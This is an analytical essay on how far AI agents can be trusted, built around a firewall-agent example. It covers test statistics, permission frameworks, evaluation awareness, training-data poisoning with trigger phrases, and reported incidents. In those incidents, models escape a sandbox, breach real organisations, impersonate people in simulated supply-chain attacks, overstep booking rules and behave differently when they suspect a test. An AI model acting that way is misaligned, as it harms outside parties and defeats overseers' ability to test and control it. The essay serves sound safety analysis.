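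Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but denies that this makes it a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. The opacity of human minds is stable, similar from person to person, and fairly safe. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals, so their hidden processes may produce decisions that no person would make. Hill says that if new kinds of human appeared as quickly and varied as much, we should not entrust our decisions to them either. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, but only in two kinds of situation.

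Hill may be too generous to people, since security agencies vet their staff because some turn out to be dangerous. But his point about familiarity is good. A manager knows roughly how a tired analyst goes wrong, but much less about how a language model does. Institutions also license and supervise human experts. And if a thousand organisations run the same model, a forged report that misleads one copy may mislead them all, whereas a thousand analysts would probably not all make the same mistake. The double-standard argument does show that opacity alone is a poor reason to reject a system, but whether a particular system deserves trust still depends on the evidence about it.

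### What a clean record proves

How strong a clean record is can be calculated. Suppose that engineers draw *n* independent tests from the firewall agent's expected work and it passes them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the record is the one at which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

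*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a run of this length would be free of failures less than one time in twenty.

After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, the record is compatible with up to ten failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot establish that. To lower the bound to one in ten million, the engineers would need about 30 million clean tests, as many actions as the agent takes in eight years. If one of the 3,000 tests had failed, the bound would be about 0.16 per cent, or 16 failures a day.

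The tests must also be independent. If the engineers wrote 30 threat reports and reworded each a hundred times, the evidence may be worth little more than 30 tests, for which the bound is about 10 per cent. The results also apply only to the version they tested, so an update to the model could make them obsolete.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Even 30 million tests without a failure show that the failure rate is low only for inputs like those tested. If the odd phrase occurs in one ordinary report in a billion, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that any of the 30 million test reports contains it. The engineers correctly announce a failure rate below one in ten million, since the true rate on ordinary reports is one in a billion. But an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every report and make the agent fail every time.

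This is a problem for any theory that judges a system by how often it is right. The version of computational reliabilism in *From understanding to justifying*, which concerns forensic evidence, allows for occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall, but this is reasonable only when the errors are accidental.

The attacker may know the phrase because he planted it in the training data. Otherwise he has to search for it. If he can buy or download the same model, he has level 2 access too, and can run the model as often as he likes without alerting the organisation he plans to attack.

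### Three replies

One reply is that testers should attack the system themselves. Shen counts inputs designed to fool a model as evidence about its behaviour, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes stress-testing among the practices that make reliability open to challenge and correction. Adversarial testing can restore a version of the bound if engineers count attackers instead of inputs. If 300 independent attackers each try for a week to break the agent and all fail, then at most about 1 per cent of similar attackers would succeed in a week. But a hostile state may have more skilled attackers and more time, and once one attacker succeeds, others can copy the method.

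Another reply is to continue testing while the system is in use. This exposes it to real inputs, including hostile ones, and can limit how long a failure lasts. If the operators notice a wrongful block and reverse it within an hour, the attacker gains only an hour. However, the operators may not notice failures that quickly. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of which are failures, and the operators review a random 1 per cent. The chance that they catch at least one failure each day is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent, so on average the failures would continue for about ten days before anyone noticed. Monitoring also comes too late when a single failure does irreversible damage.

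The third reply is to use the system for fewer tasks. Shen would combine estimates of trustworthiness with an analysis of the consequences to decide how much people should stay involved in a model's decisions. Narrower use can also remove the sampling problem. If the agent receives a form with four fields, each with ten possible values, instead of free text, and keeps no memory between forms, there are only 10,000 possible inputs, and the engineers can test them all. An attacker can still lie on the form, but cannot send an input that nobody has tried. However, the agent can no longer use anything in a threat report that does not fit the form, and handling such information may have been the reason for using a language model.

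## The view that limits and accountability should decide

People who hold this view would decide whether to permit the use of an AI system based on measures an organisation can arrange for itself: narrow authority for the system, checks by outsiders, and people who answer for the result. They do not expect anyone ever to understand an AI system fully, or tests to make up the difference.

Dykstra points out that security teams already defend software they did not write and cannot fully inspect, because suppliers assemble it from open-source packages, cloud services and other companies' components. An agent makes this harder because, even if Anthropic's researchers could identify every concept in Claude, an operator would not know in advance what a stranger will write in a threat report that the agent reads.

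This argument is convincing about whole systems, but it leaves open how much understanding an organisation should require, since partial understanding could mean understanding 5 per cent of a system or 95 per cent.

### Permission for a use, not for a model

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that knowledge of a model's mechanism is valuable evidence but should not determine whether anyone may use the model. Theirs is a position paper and relies on other people's experiments. They say that understanding is unnecessary where somebody can check the outputs independently, and insufficient because people may understand a system completely and still use it badly. Anyone can read Rudin's three rules for predicting rearrest, for instance, but a court that applied them without monitoring the results or hearing appeals would be hard to defend.

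Few people commit the fallacy outright. Amodei, for example, wants inspection of internals but opposes requiring it by law now. The paper is more useful for its proposed alternative of giving permission for a particular use.

A model's abilities vary sharply between similar tasks. In a field experiment that Konrad and colleagues cite, consultants who used AI did better on many tasks, but on one complex managerial problem they were 19 percentage points less likely to find a correct solution than consultants without it. (The experiment used a model from 2023, so current models probably have different weak spots.) Permitting the model for every task would have led to worse results on that problem, while banning it would have lost the gains on the others. Similarly, an agent that reliably recognises forged invoices may be poor at deciding which network connections to cut.

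Permission therefore goes to a named organisation for a stated use. If a thousand companies download the same free model, each has to justify its own use. The model may be acceptable for drafting letters but not for diagnosing patients unsupervised.

Konrad and colleagues also cite a clinical study as evidence that understanding does not guarantee control. Its researchers found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well they could detect information about hazards inside a model and how well the model's answers reflected it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because finding a piece of information in a model is much less than understanding the mechanism. And an official deciding whether to permit a system mainly needs to know whether it has a fault, even if nobody can repair it.

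They concede that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect hidden aims, and that such evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. For models that might deceive their developers, this is close to the view they are criticising.

### The comparison with surgeons

Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons' minds work. They rely on examinations, supervised practice, records of patient outcomes, malpractice liability and a procedure for revoking licences. Konrad and colleagues point out that the examinations may test what a surgeon knows about the mechanisms of disease, but nobody examines the neural processes behind the surgeon's judgement. Requiring people to understand every AI system's mechanism before trusting it would therefore depart from how societies normally grant authority.

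Their own point about uneven abilities weakens the comparison. A surgeon who passes the examinations can probably also manage closely related tasks, but a model that passes may fail at one of them. This supports narrow permissions, but it means that an examination reveals less about a model than about a person.

Dykstra raises a different difficulty, giving four reasons why relying on a software agent differs from relying on a colleague.

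- **Responsibility.** Investigators can question a colleague who approved a firewall change, and an employer or a court can punish them. An agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless somebody has arranged it beforehand.
- **Pace.** Meetings, sign-offs and audits developed to suit the speed at which people work, and agents produce far more than these can handle.
- **Manipulation by outsiders.** Anyone who can influence what an agent reads may be able to steer it. Deceiving a colleague usually takes more effort, and organisations train their staff to resist it.
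- **Signs of doubt.** People say that they do not know, or ask for help, and their colleagues learn to read these signs. Current AI systems write fluently in nearly the same tone whether or not they have good grounds.

Dykstra claims that institutions took centuries to build the safeguards around human work, and that AI agents start without them. He does not claim that relying on people is safe, since employees also betray their employers and pass responsibility to one another. If he is right about the safeguards, the comparison with surgeons supports using AI only where somebody has built equivalent ones.

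Some of these differences will be easier to remove than others. An organisation can assign responsibility for an agent immediately, and developers may train models to express doubt more accurately. Vulnerability to manipulation is harder to remove, because no contract or licence prevents an agent from treating a forged report as genuine.

### Six properties, of which the weakest decides

Konrad and colleagues call their proposal "calibrated verification", using "verification" broadly to cover expert review, monitoring and appeals as well as checks against a specification. They say a use of AI needs six properties, each meant to prevent a particular kind of failure. The use must be confined to a stated domain, open to independent checks and monitored after release. Somebody must be accountable for it, the people it affects must be able to contest it, and the organisation must be ready to revoke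 it.

For a deployment *d*, the score *v*ᵢ(*d*) is 1 if property *i* is present and well enough documented, and 0 if it is not. The overall result is

VC_min(*d*) = min(*v*₁, ..., *v*₆),

where VC stands for "Verification Coverage". The minimum of six ones and zeros is 1 only if all six are 1. A deployment with five of the properties would average 0.83, which sounds respectable, but its minimum is 0 and it does not get permission. Konrad and colleagues chose this rule so that excellent test results cannot make up for the absence of anybody with the power to withdraw the system. Even a result of 1 only allows officials to consider the deployment, because they still have to judge the remaining risk.

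To apply the rule to the firewall agent, suppose that the security centre has already put some safeguards around it.

| Property | Arrangements for the firewall agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated domain | The agent may block single outside addresses, and the firewall rejects any other change it attempts | 1 |
| Independent checks | Before each change, a separate tool confirms that the payroll server can still reach the bank | 1 |
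| Monitoring | Operators review a random 1 per cent of its actions | 1 |
| Accountability | The deployment record names the head of the centre | 1 |
| Contestability | A company whose address it blocks has nobody to complain to | 0 |
| Revocation | Staff can switch it off, but nobody has settled when they must do so or who gives the order | 0 |

The agent's average is 0.67, but its minimum is 0, so it is not allowed to run. The centre could fix both gaps fairly cheaply. It could staff an address for complaints and measure how quickly it answers them. It could also require the duty manager, within 15 minutes of a second wrongful block in a day, to restrict the agent to making recommendations. The minimum would then be 1.

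But several of these scores of 1 are generous. The payroll tool cannot check whether a blocked address is hostile. Operators who review only 1 per cent of the actions may not notice a failure for days. The measures Konrad and colleagues suggest mostly record whether an arrangement exists, and less often how well it works. The version of the agent with the fault triggered by the odd phrase could therefore score 1 on all six properties. The arrangements would limit the damage and help the centre recover, but the score would not reveal the fault in advance.

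Contestability also works differently when there is an adversary. Konrad and colleagues developed their idea largely for medicine, credit, employment and criminal justice, where appeals usually come from patients, borrowers, job applicants or defendants. In a security centre, an intruder whose address the agent has blocked could also appeal, and the reasons the centre gives might reveal how it spotted the intrusion. The centre would therefore have to hear complaints without explaining every decision.

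The rule is very demanding by present standards. A review cited by Konrad and colleagues found that the documents for only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (9.0 per cent) contained a prospective study of how the device would perform once on the market. If the documents leave out no such studies, the rule would bar the other 630 devices.

Konrad and colleagues also rate the existing arrangements in five fields as high, medium or low on each property, and every field has at least one low rating. Medicine and credit are rated low on monitoring, and hiring is rated low on revocation. Autonomous systems and critical infrastructure are rated low on contestability, because pedestrians and nearby communities have little way to challenge a system that endangers them. Criminal justice has four low ratings. They describe the ratings as illustrative and would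 use them to decide what to repair next. But the formula has no value for a medium rating, so somebody would have to decide when a partial safeguard counts as 1.

### Accountable partial understanding

Dykstra is more concerned with whether safeguards keep working when a system changes or someone attacks it. He calls his aim "accountable partial understanding" and sets six conditions for it. The examples below apply them to the firewall agent.

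- **Bounded scope and explicit assumptions.** The centre records that it tested the agent on reports in English from four suppliers, and claims nothing about other reports.
- **Inspectable evidence.** An investigator can examine the alert and the report behind a block without relying on the agent's summary of them.
- **Assigned responsibility.** A named person accepts the evidence and the uncertainty that remains.
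- **Visible residual unknowns.** A register lists what nobody has tested or explained, such as the agent's response to reports in other languages.
- **Actionability.** The operator on duty gets the information needed to reverse a block quickly, while an auditor gets a fuller record.
- **Maintenance over time.** When a supplier updates the model, the centre stops relying on old test results until somebody has checked that they still apply.

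The register is the most distinctive of these. Organisations often list the risks a manager has accepted, but Dykstra wants each unknown tied to a particular claim and person, with a stated response. Acceptance of an unknown may also expire. For example, the centre might tolerate an agent working from incomplete data during an emergency but not for the six months after it.

Dykstra proposes two measures. The first, evidence linkage, is the extent to which people can trace each claim behind an action to evidence they can inspect, to stated assumptions and to a responsible person. For example, if the agent's decision to block an address rests on five claims and investigators can fully trace four of them, one could put its evidence linkage at 80 per cent, although Dykstra does not set a scale.

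Invalidation latency is the time between a change that makes earlier knowledge out of date and the system detecting this. If the supplier updates the model at midnight and the centre's controls detect the update at six in the morning, the latency is six hours. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would take about 2,500 in that time, all trusted on the basis of tests of the previous model.

Auditors can measure this latency by deliberately making changes. They might disconnect a sensor, alter the agent's instructions or give it a new tool, then check whether the system identifies the affected claims, reduces the agent's authority and updates the register. This is better than only recording that a safeguard exists, because the test can show that the safeguard doesn't work.

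So far, though, this proposal has no experimental results. Dykstra admits that measures of this sort are difficult to put into practice and that without them his idea may remain just an appealing concept. He works at RTX BBN Technologies, part of a defence contractor, and such companies stand to gain if armed forces accept systems that nobody fully understands. But his conditions would also make those systems more expensive to supply, which gives the same companies a reason to oppose them.

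He also expects attackers to target the safeguards. They may tamper with logs, plant misleading material for the agent to summarise or overwhelm reviewers with plausible changes. The register of unknowns would be particularly useful to steal, since it lists what the defenders know least about.

### What government agencies advise

Security agencies have adopted much of this position but still ask for understanding. CISA and eight other agencies wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which concerns the computers that control physical systems such as dams, water treatment plants and traffic signals. The first principle, "Understand AI", means that operators should know the risks, know how to develop and run an AI system securely, and train their staff, none of which requires knowing the system's internal mechanism.

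They do list lack of explainability as a risk, because it makes errors harder to diagnose, which lengthens recovery and complicates audits. They advise operators to explore interpretable models where possible. But they consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI are adequate for this equipment.

The agencies are much firmer about limits. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also say a plant should send data out to an AI system so that the system needs no standing access to the plant's network. A person should be involved before AI actively controls equipment, and the plant should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails. Manual control requires staff who can still run the equipment by hand, and the agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may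 lose that skill.

CISA and its co-authors give a suitably modest worked example, in which an AI system predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The risk they name is replacing equipment too early. They stress that all their advice is voluntary.

In the Five Eyes guidance on AI agents, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026, the agencies tell organisations to confine agents to low-risk tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They illustrate the risk with a company that lets an agent approve purchases and gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The company is slow to notice because the actions come from a trusted agent and look legitimate in the audit logs.

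To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving each agent only the privileges its task requires and forbidding it to change them. The most powerful privileges should come from temporary credentials, which the system issues only when the agent needs them. A person should approve any high-impact action in advance, and the designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions count as high-impact. Organisations should increase an agent's independence in stages and reduce it after failures. Until standards and evaluation methods mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

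Their examples of actions that need a person's approval include system resets and network egress (traffic leaving the network). An agent that rewrites firewall rules while the operator is still reading the alert probably goes against this advice.

In the same guidance, the agencies ask developers to use interpretability tools and to include only components that the owner "fully understands". Taken literally, the second request would exclude every large language model, and so every agent the guidance covers. The agencies probably mean that an owner should know what a component may do and accept the risks, since they mention both in the same sentence. That would mean understanding how the component behaves, which is easier than understanding its mechanism but still difficult when the component is an agent.

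### Safety cases, audits and European law

In some industries, companies have long had to argue that a system is safe before using it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This definition fits the idea that permission applies to a particular use of a system.

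A safety case can draw on understanding, tests or limits. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for advanced AI, discusses four types of argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One is that the system is unable to cause one, and another is that the measures controlling it are strong enough to prevent one. Neither argument requires knowing how the model reaches its decisions.

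The claim in a small safety case for the firewall agent might be that the agent cannot cut the payroll server off from the bank. The argument would be that every change passes through the separate tool, which rejects any rule that breaks the connection. The evidence would include tests of the tool and proof that the agent cannot bypass it. One assumption would be that the list of the bank's addresses is correct. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can then challenge a particular step.

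Dykstra considers such arguments the closest precedent for his proposal, but warns that they traditionally assume a stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage. An agent may break all three assumptions, because its model, instructions and tools can change every week and AI may have produced part of the evidence. Replacing the model would not affect the payroll argument, which never depended on it, but would invalidate a claim that the agent rarely blocks legitimate addresses.

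OpenAI has applied similar reasoning to its own research. In August 2026 it decided that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability and required its strictest security safeguards for work on them. It kept a significant number of jobs paused until they met the new standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company also delayed its largest planned training run of one kind while it established, in its words, "more evidence of alignment". This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, as a safety case does, but OpenAI itself decided when the evidence was good enough.

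Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called in September for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane asked that the rules bind both OpenAI and its competitors, and promised to support state laws until Congress acts. Some legal duties already exist under a Californian law and the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses severe risks under both. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might escape human oversight.

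Outside auditors could judge whether a company's evidence is good enough if they are independent and can see what they need. Konrad and colleagues would have them check how the company produced its evidence and disclose their conflicts of interest. Auditors could publish most of their methods while keeping sensitive tests secret, and would report disagreements instead of hiding them in an average.

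Existing audits are often much narrower. New York City prohibits employers from using automated hiring tools without a recent bias audit and a public summary of the results. Konrad and colleagues observe that an audit can reveal that a tool disadvantages a group without giving a rejected applicant a real way to challenge it, and that a bad result does not automatically lead to the tool's withdrawal. For a firewall agent, an annual audit would also soon be out of date. An auditor who tested invalidation latency would at least learn whether the centre notices when an audit is out of date.

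The EU will make several of these safeguards compulsory, but later than it had planned. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and an assessment of conformity with the law. Providers must also monitor their systems after release. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates:

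- 2 December 2027 for specified uses in areas such as employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, instead of 2 August 2026
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers

Not every AI system in those areas counts as high-risk, so the duties would not apply to a firewall agent merely because a power company runs it. Konrad and colleagues note that where the duties do apply, regulators can check how a system performs in use without access to its mechanism.

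### The cost of narrow permissions

Limits cap both the damage an agent can do and its usefulness. Suppose the security centre lets the firewall agent block at most 20 addresses at a time, for an hour each. An attacker who completely controls the agent can then cause no more than 20 wrongful blocks at once. But if an intruder uses 300 addresses, the agent has to leave 280 of them open.

Human approval has a similar drawback. If a person needs two minutes to consider each of 10,000 daily actions, the centre needs 333 hours of work a day, or about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. Under that pressure, the staff would probably approve almost everything. Dykstra calls an operator in this position a "liability sink" because they take the blame for decisions they had neither the time nor the evidence to judge.

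Defenders also have reason to want more autonomy for their agents, since attackers use capable agents. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) expects agents to become a "force multiplier" for defenders, but advises organisations to begin with lower-risk uses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that one model's persistence over long tasks helped it solve difficult problems, but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

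Dykstra proposes making the agent's authority depend on how easily people can reverse its actions. The firewall agent could impose a temporary block immediately, but an operator would have to confirm a permanent one. The agent would also have less authority when the evidence was thin, such as when half the sensors were offline. This is sensible for most firewall changes and recovers much of the agent's speed. It does not help with actions that nobody can undo, such as sending confidential files to an outsider, and even a temporary block may last too long if it stops an emergency service.

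Limits can also fail. The Australian Signals Directorate made its comments after models under test at OpenAI escaped from the environment meant to contain them. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw they had found in third-party software that OpenAI hosted, gained access to the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, but the isolation, which depended on the flawed software, was still supposed to hold.

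Limits are still useful, because engineers can usually inspect a program that enforces permissions far more thoroughly than they can inspect a language model, especially if they keep the program short. The view that limits should decide therefore still requires somebody to understand the software around the model, though not the model itself.

Both the Australian agency and its Five Eyes partners recommend widening an agent's permissions gradually as confidence grows. During limited internal use of its long-running model, OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. The same failures might have done more harm if access had been wider from the start.

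However, a good record under narrow permissions shows only how an agent behaves under those permissions. The agent may not have had the chance to make the worst mistakes, so whoever approves the next stage needs some reason to think it will continue to behave well. An attacker who has planted the odd phrase in the training data can also wait while the agent can block only 20 addresses for an hour, then use the phrase once the centre gives the agent control of the whole firewall.

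## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Supporters of all three views rely on tests at some point, if only to decide when an agent should have wider permissions. A test can mislead them in three ways. The model may behave differently because it detects the test, or a rare condition that the test left out may change its behaviour in use. The testers may also be wrong about the test environment, for example by believing that an open network is closed.

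### Telling a test from real work

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. According to Konrad and colleagues, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

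The score is the probability that a model, given one test transcript and one real one, rates the test transcript as more test-like. Gemini's score of 0.83 means it ordered about five pairs in six correctly, where guessing would score 0.5. The score doesn't measure how many single transcripts it classified correctly, or whether it would have thought about tests unprompted. Li and colleagues treat the direct question as an upper bound on what a model notices unprompted, because a model that cannot tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it otherwise. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The best score on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95.

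Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and more recent transcripts. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. But the scores depend heavily on the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.76 this time, and differences in which model had written the replies accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings of real transcripts. Some apparent test recognition may therefore be a reaction to another model's style.

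### What the newest system cards report

For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document describing the model's tests and risks, OpenAI simulated how its models would continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It then searched the models' reasoning text for suggestions that the task might be a test. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, ran the same kind of search in its own tests for deception and sabotage.

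Anthropic uses a different measure. Its investigators inspect a model's internals during audits and count the transcripts in which awareness of being tested appears to shape a particular choice, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

| Tester | Model | Cases with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
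| Apollo Research | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Only figures from the same tester are comparable. Apollo's figures are for one reasoning setting, and at the highest setting Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent. Counts based on reasoning text probably miss many cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that six open models distinguished tests from real use internally but rarely mentioned it.

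Apollo had three days to test Astra, and the model was often aware that it was being tested. For these reasons, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The same caution applies to good results from anyone else who tests a model that often suspects it is being tested.

Models can learn to look out for tests without being taught to. Li and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it would be graded during training meant only to improve its abilities. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 per cent of cases early in its training and 80 per cent by the end. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models.

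### Whether recognition changes behaviour

If a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, its suspicion does not make the test a worse predictor of its behaviour in use. Some studies, including two cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), found little effect. Sheshadri and colleagues compared how far 25 models complied with requests when they had reason to think they were being observed and when they did not. The gap was above 1 per cent in only five models. Knecht and colleagues found that a model's stated awareness of being tested had a limited effect on its behaviour.

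*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a newer model, using a task that tempts it to cheat. In some runs, the prompt included an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57 and 53 per cent. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But since nothing else changed, it is fairly clear that the added line caused the difference.

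Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of how six OpenAI models behaved in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of real coding work. The test measured whether a model respects warnings, such as a message denying it access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

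The models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones.

A simple model shows how much awareness could matter to the security centre. Suppose that the firewall agent recognises a share *s* of tests and mistakes a share *r* of real situations for tests. In the worst case, it never fails when it suspects a test and fails with probability *q* otherwise. Then

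failure rate in tests = (1 − *s*) × *q*

failure rate in use = (1 − *r*) × *q*

so the failure rate in use is (1 − *r*)/(1 − *s*) times the rate in tests. If *s* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.1, this factor is 9. The 3,000 clean tests that seemed to limit the agent to ten failures a day would then be compatible with 90. As *s* approaches 1, clean tests stop limiting the failure rate at all.

Testers can reduce *s* by making tests more realistic. OpenAI's simulated coding tasks begin with real work. When a judge model compared real continuations of that work with Astra's simulated ones, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time. With a perfect simulation, it would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. Astra produced 53 per cent fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol in these simulations, and about 57 per cent fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed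 signs of suspecting a test. Stated awareness therefore does not explain Astra's better result, though unstated awareness might. Infobae also reports OpenAI's warning that a test one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next.

### Planted responses

So far, the odd phrase that sets off one version of the firewall agent has been only an assumption. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how many documents an attacker would need to slip into a model's training data to make the model react to such a phrase. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

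Researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a response, while 100 were not. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

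The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger. In follow-up experiments, phrases that resembled the trigger rarely set off the response, so testers who tried one would have little indication that they were close.

In the main experiments, however, the planted response was only gibberish, and in a follow-up it was a switch from English to German. Teaching an agent to block a particular address may take more documents. The planted responses also weakened slowly as the researchers continued training on clean text. In another experiment, they planted a more dangerous response, which was to comply with harmful requests the model would otherwise refuse. But they planted it in the smaller set of examples used later in training, which may be harder for an outsider to reach.

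These results also suggest that filtering the data may not be enough. A filter that removed 60 per cent of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, too few for the attack to work in these experiments. But an attacker who planted 625 would still have 250 left after the same filtering.

A rare condition can also change an agent's behaviour when no attacker is involved. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to an AI assistant that a customer had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. An ordinary request and a weakly protected system were enough to produce this behaviour, which a developer testing the assistant on a well-protected system would not have seen.

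### Tests that are not what the testers think

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Such a mistake is both dangerous and misleading, because testers who believe that everything a model can reach is simulated have no reason to stop a real attack and may record it as a success.

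A model can also be wrong about whether its environment is simulated. In OpenAI's system card for Astra, UK AISI observes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before acting outside their task. A model that attacks only targets it believes are simulated is safe only if that belief is always correct, and realistic tests make simulated targets harder to tell from real ones.

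Misconfiguration can also produce wrong scores. On 3 September, OpenAI published Astra's scores on a test of medical answers. It corrected them 19 days later because it had set up the test incorrectly.

### Dangerous behaviour that tests found

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI says the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems they were not. AISI had switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the companies' safeguards against misuse to measure what the models could do.

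Agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that no agent broke out of the test environment, unlike OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face incident. The institute knew the internet connection was open but relied on instructions to keep the agents within bounds. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says a second testing organisation reported similar cases on the same day.

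The runs showed that tests can find dangerous behaviour that nobody asked for, and can hurt people outside the test in the process. The runs give less evidence of how often such behaviour would happen in ordinary use, where the companies' safeguards are normally on.

UK AISI then built a test in which other language models simulated every tool and website, so Astra could not reach anything real. Astra worked on a hard cyber security challenge after earlier attempts had failed, with internet access that appeared to have been left on by accident. In some runs, it attacked outside suppliers of open-source software, even inventing identities to win their developers' trust. According to OpenAI's system card, this happened in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 in 500.

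On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 per cent for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 29.2 is well above 12, the two reports probably used different versions of the test or counted different things.

OpenAI's test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. After the Hugging Face incident, the company gave models extremely hard security problems and planted an easier target outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. Both tests measure whether a model stays within bounds when its task is too hard, yet a buyer who saw only one of them would choose a different model depending on which it was. OpenAI warns that its result covers only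 two planted targets and is limited evidence about other tasks.

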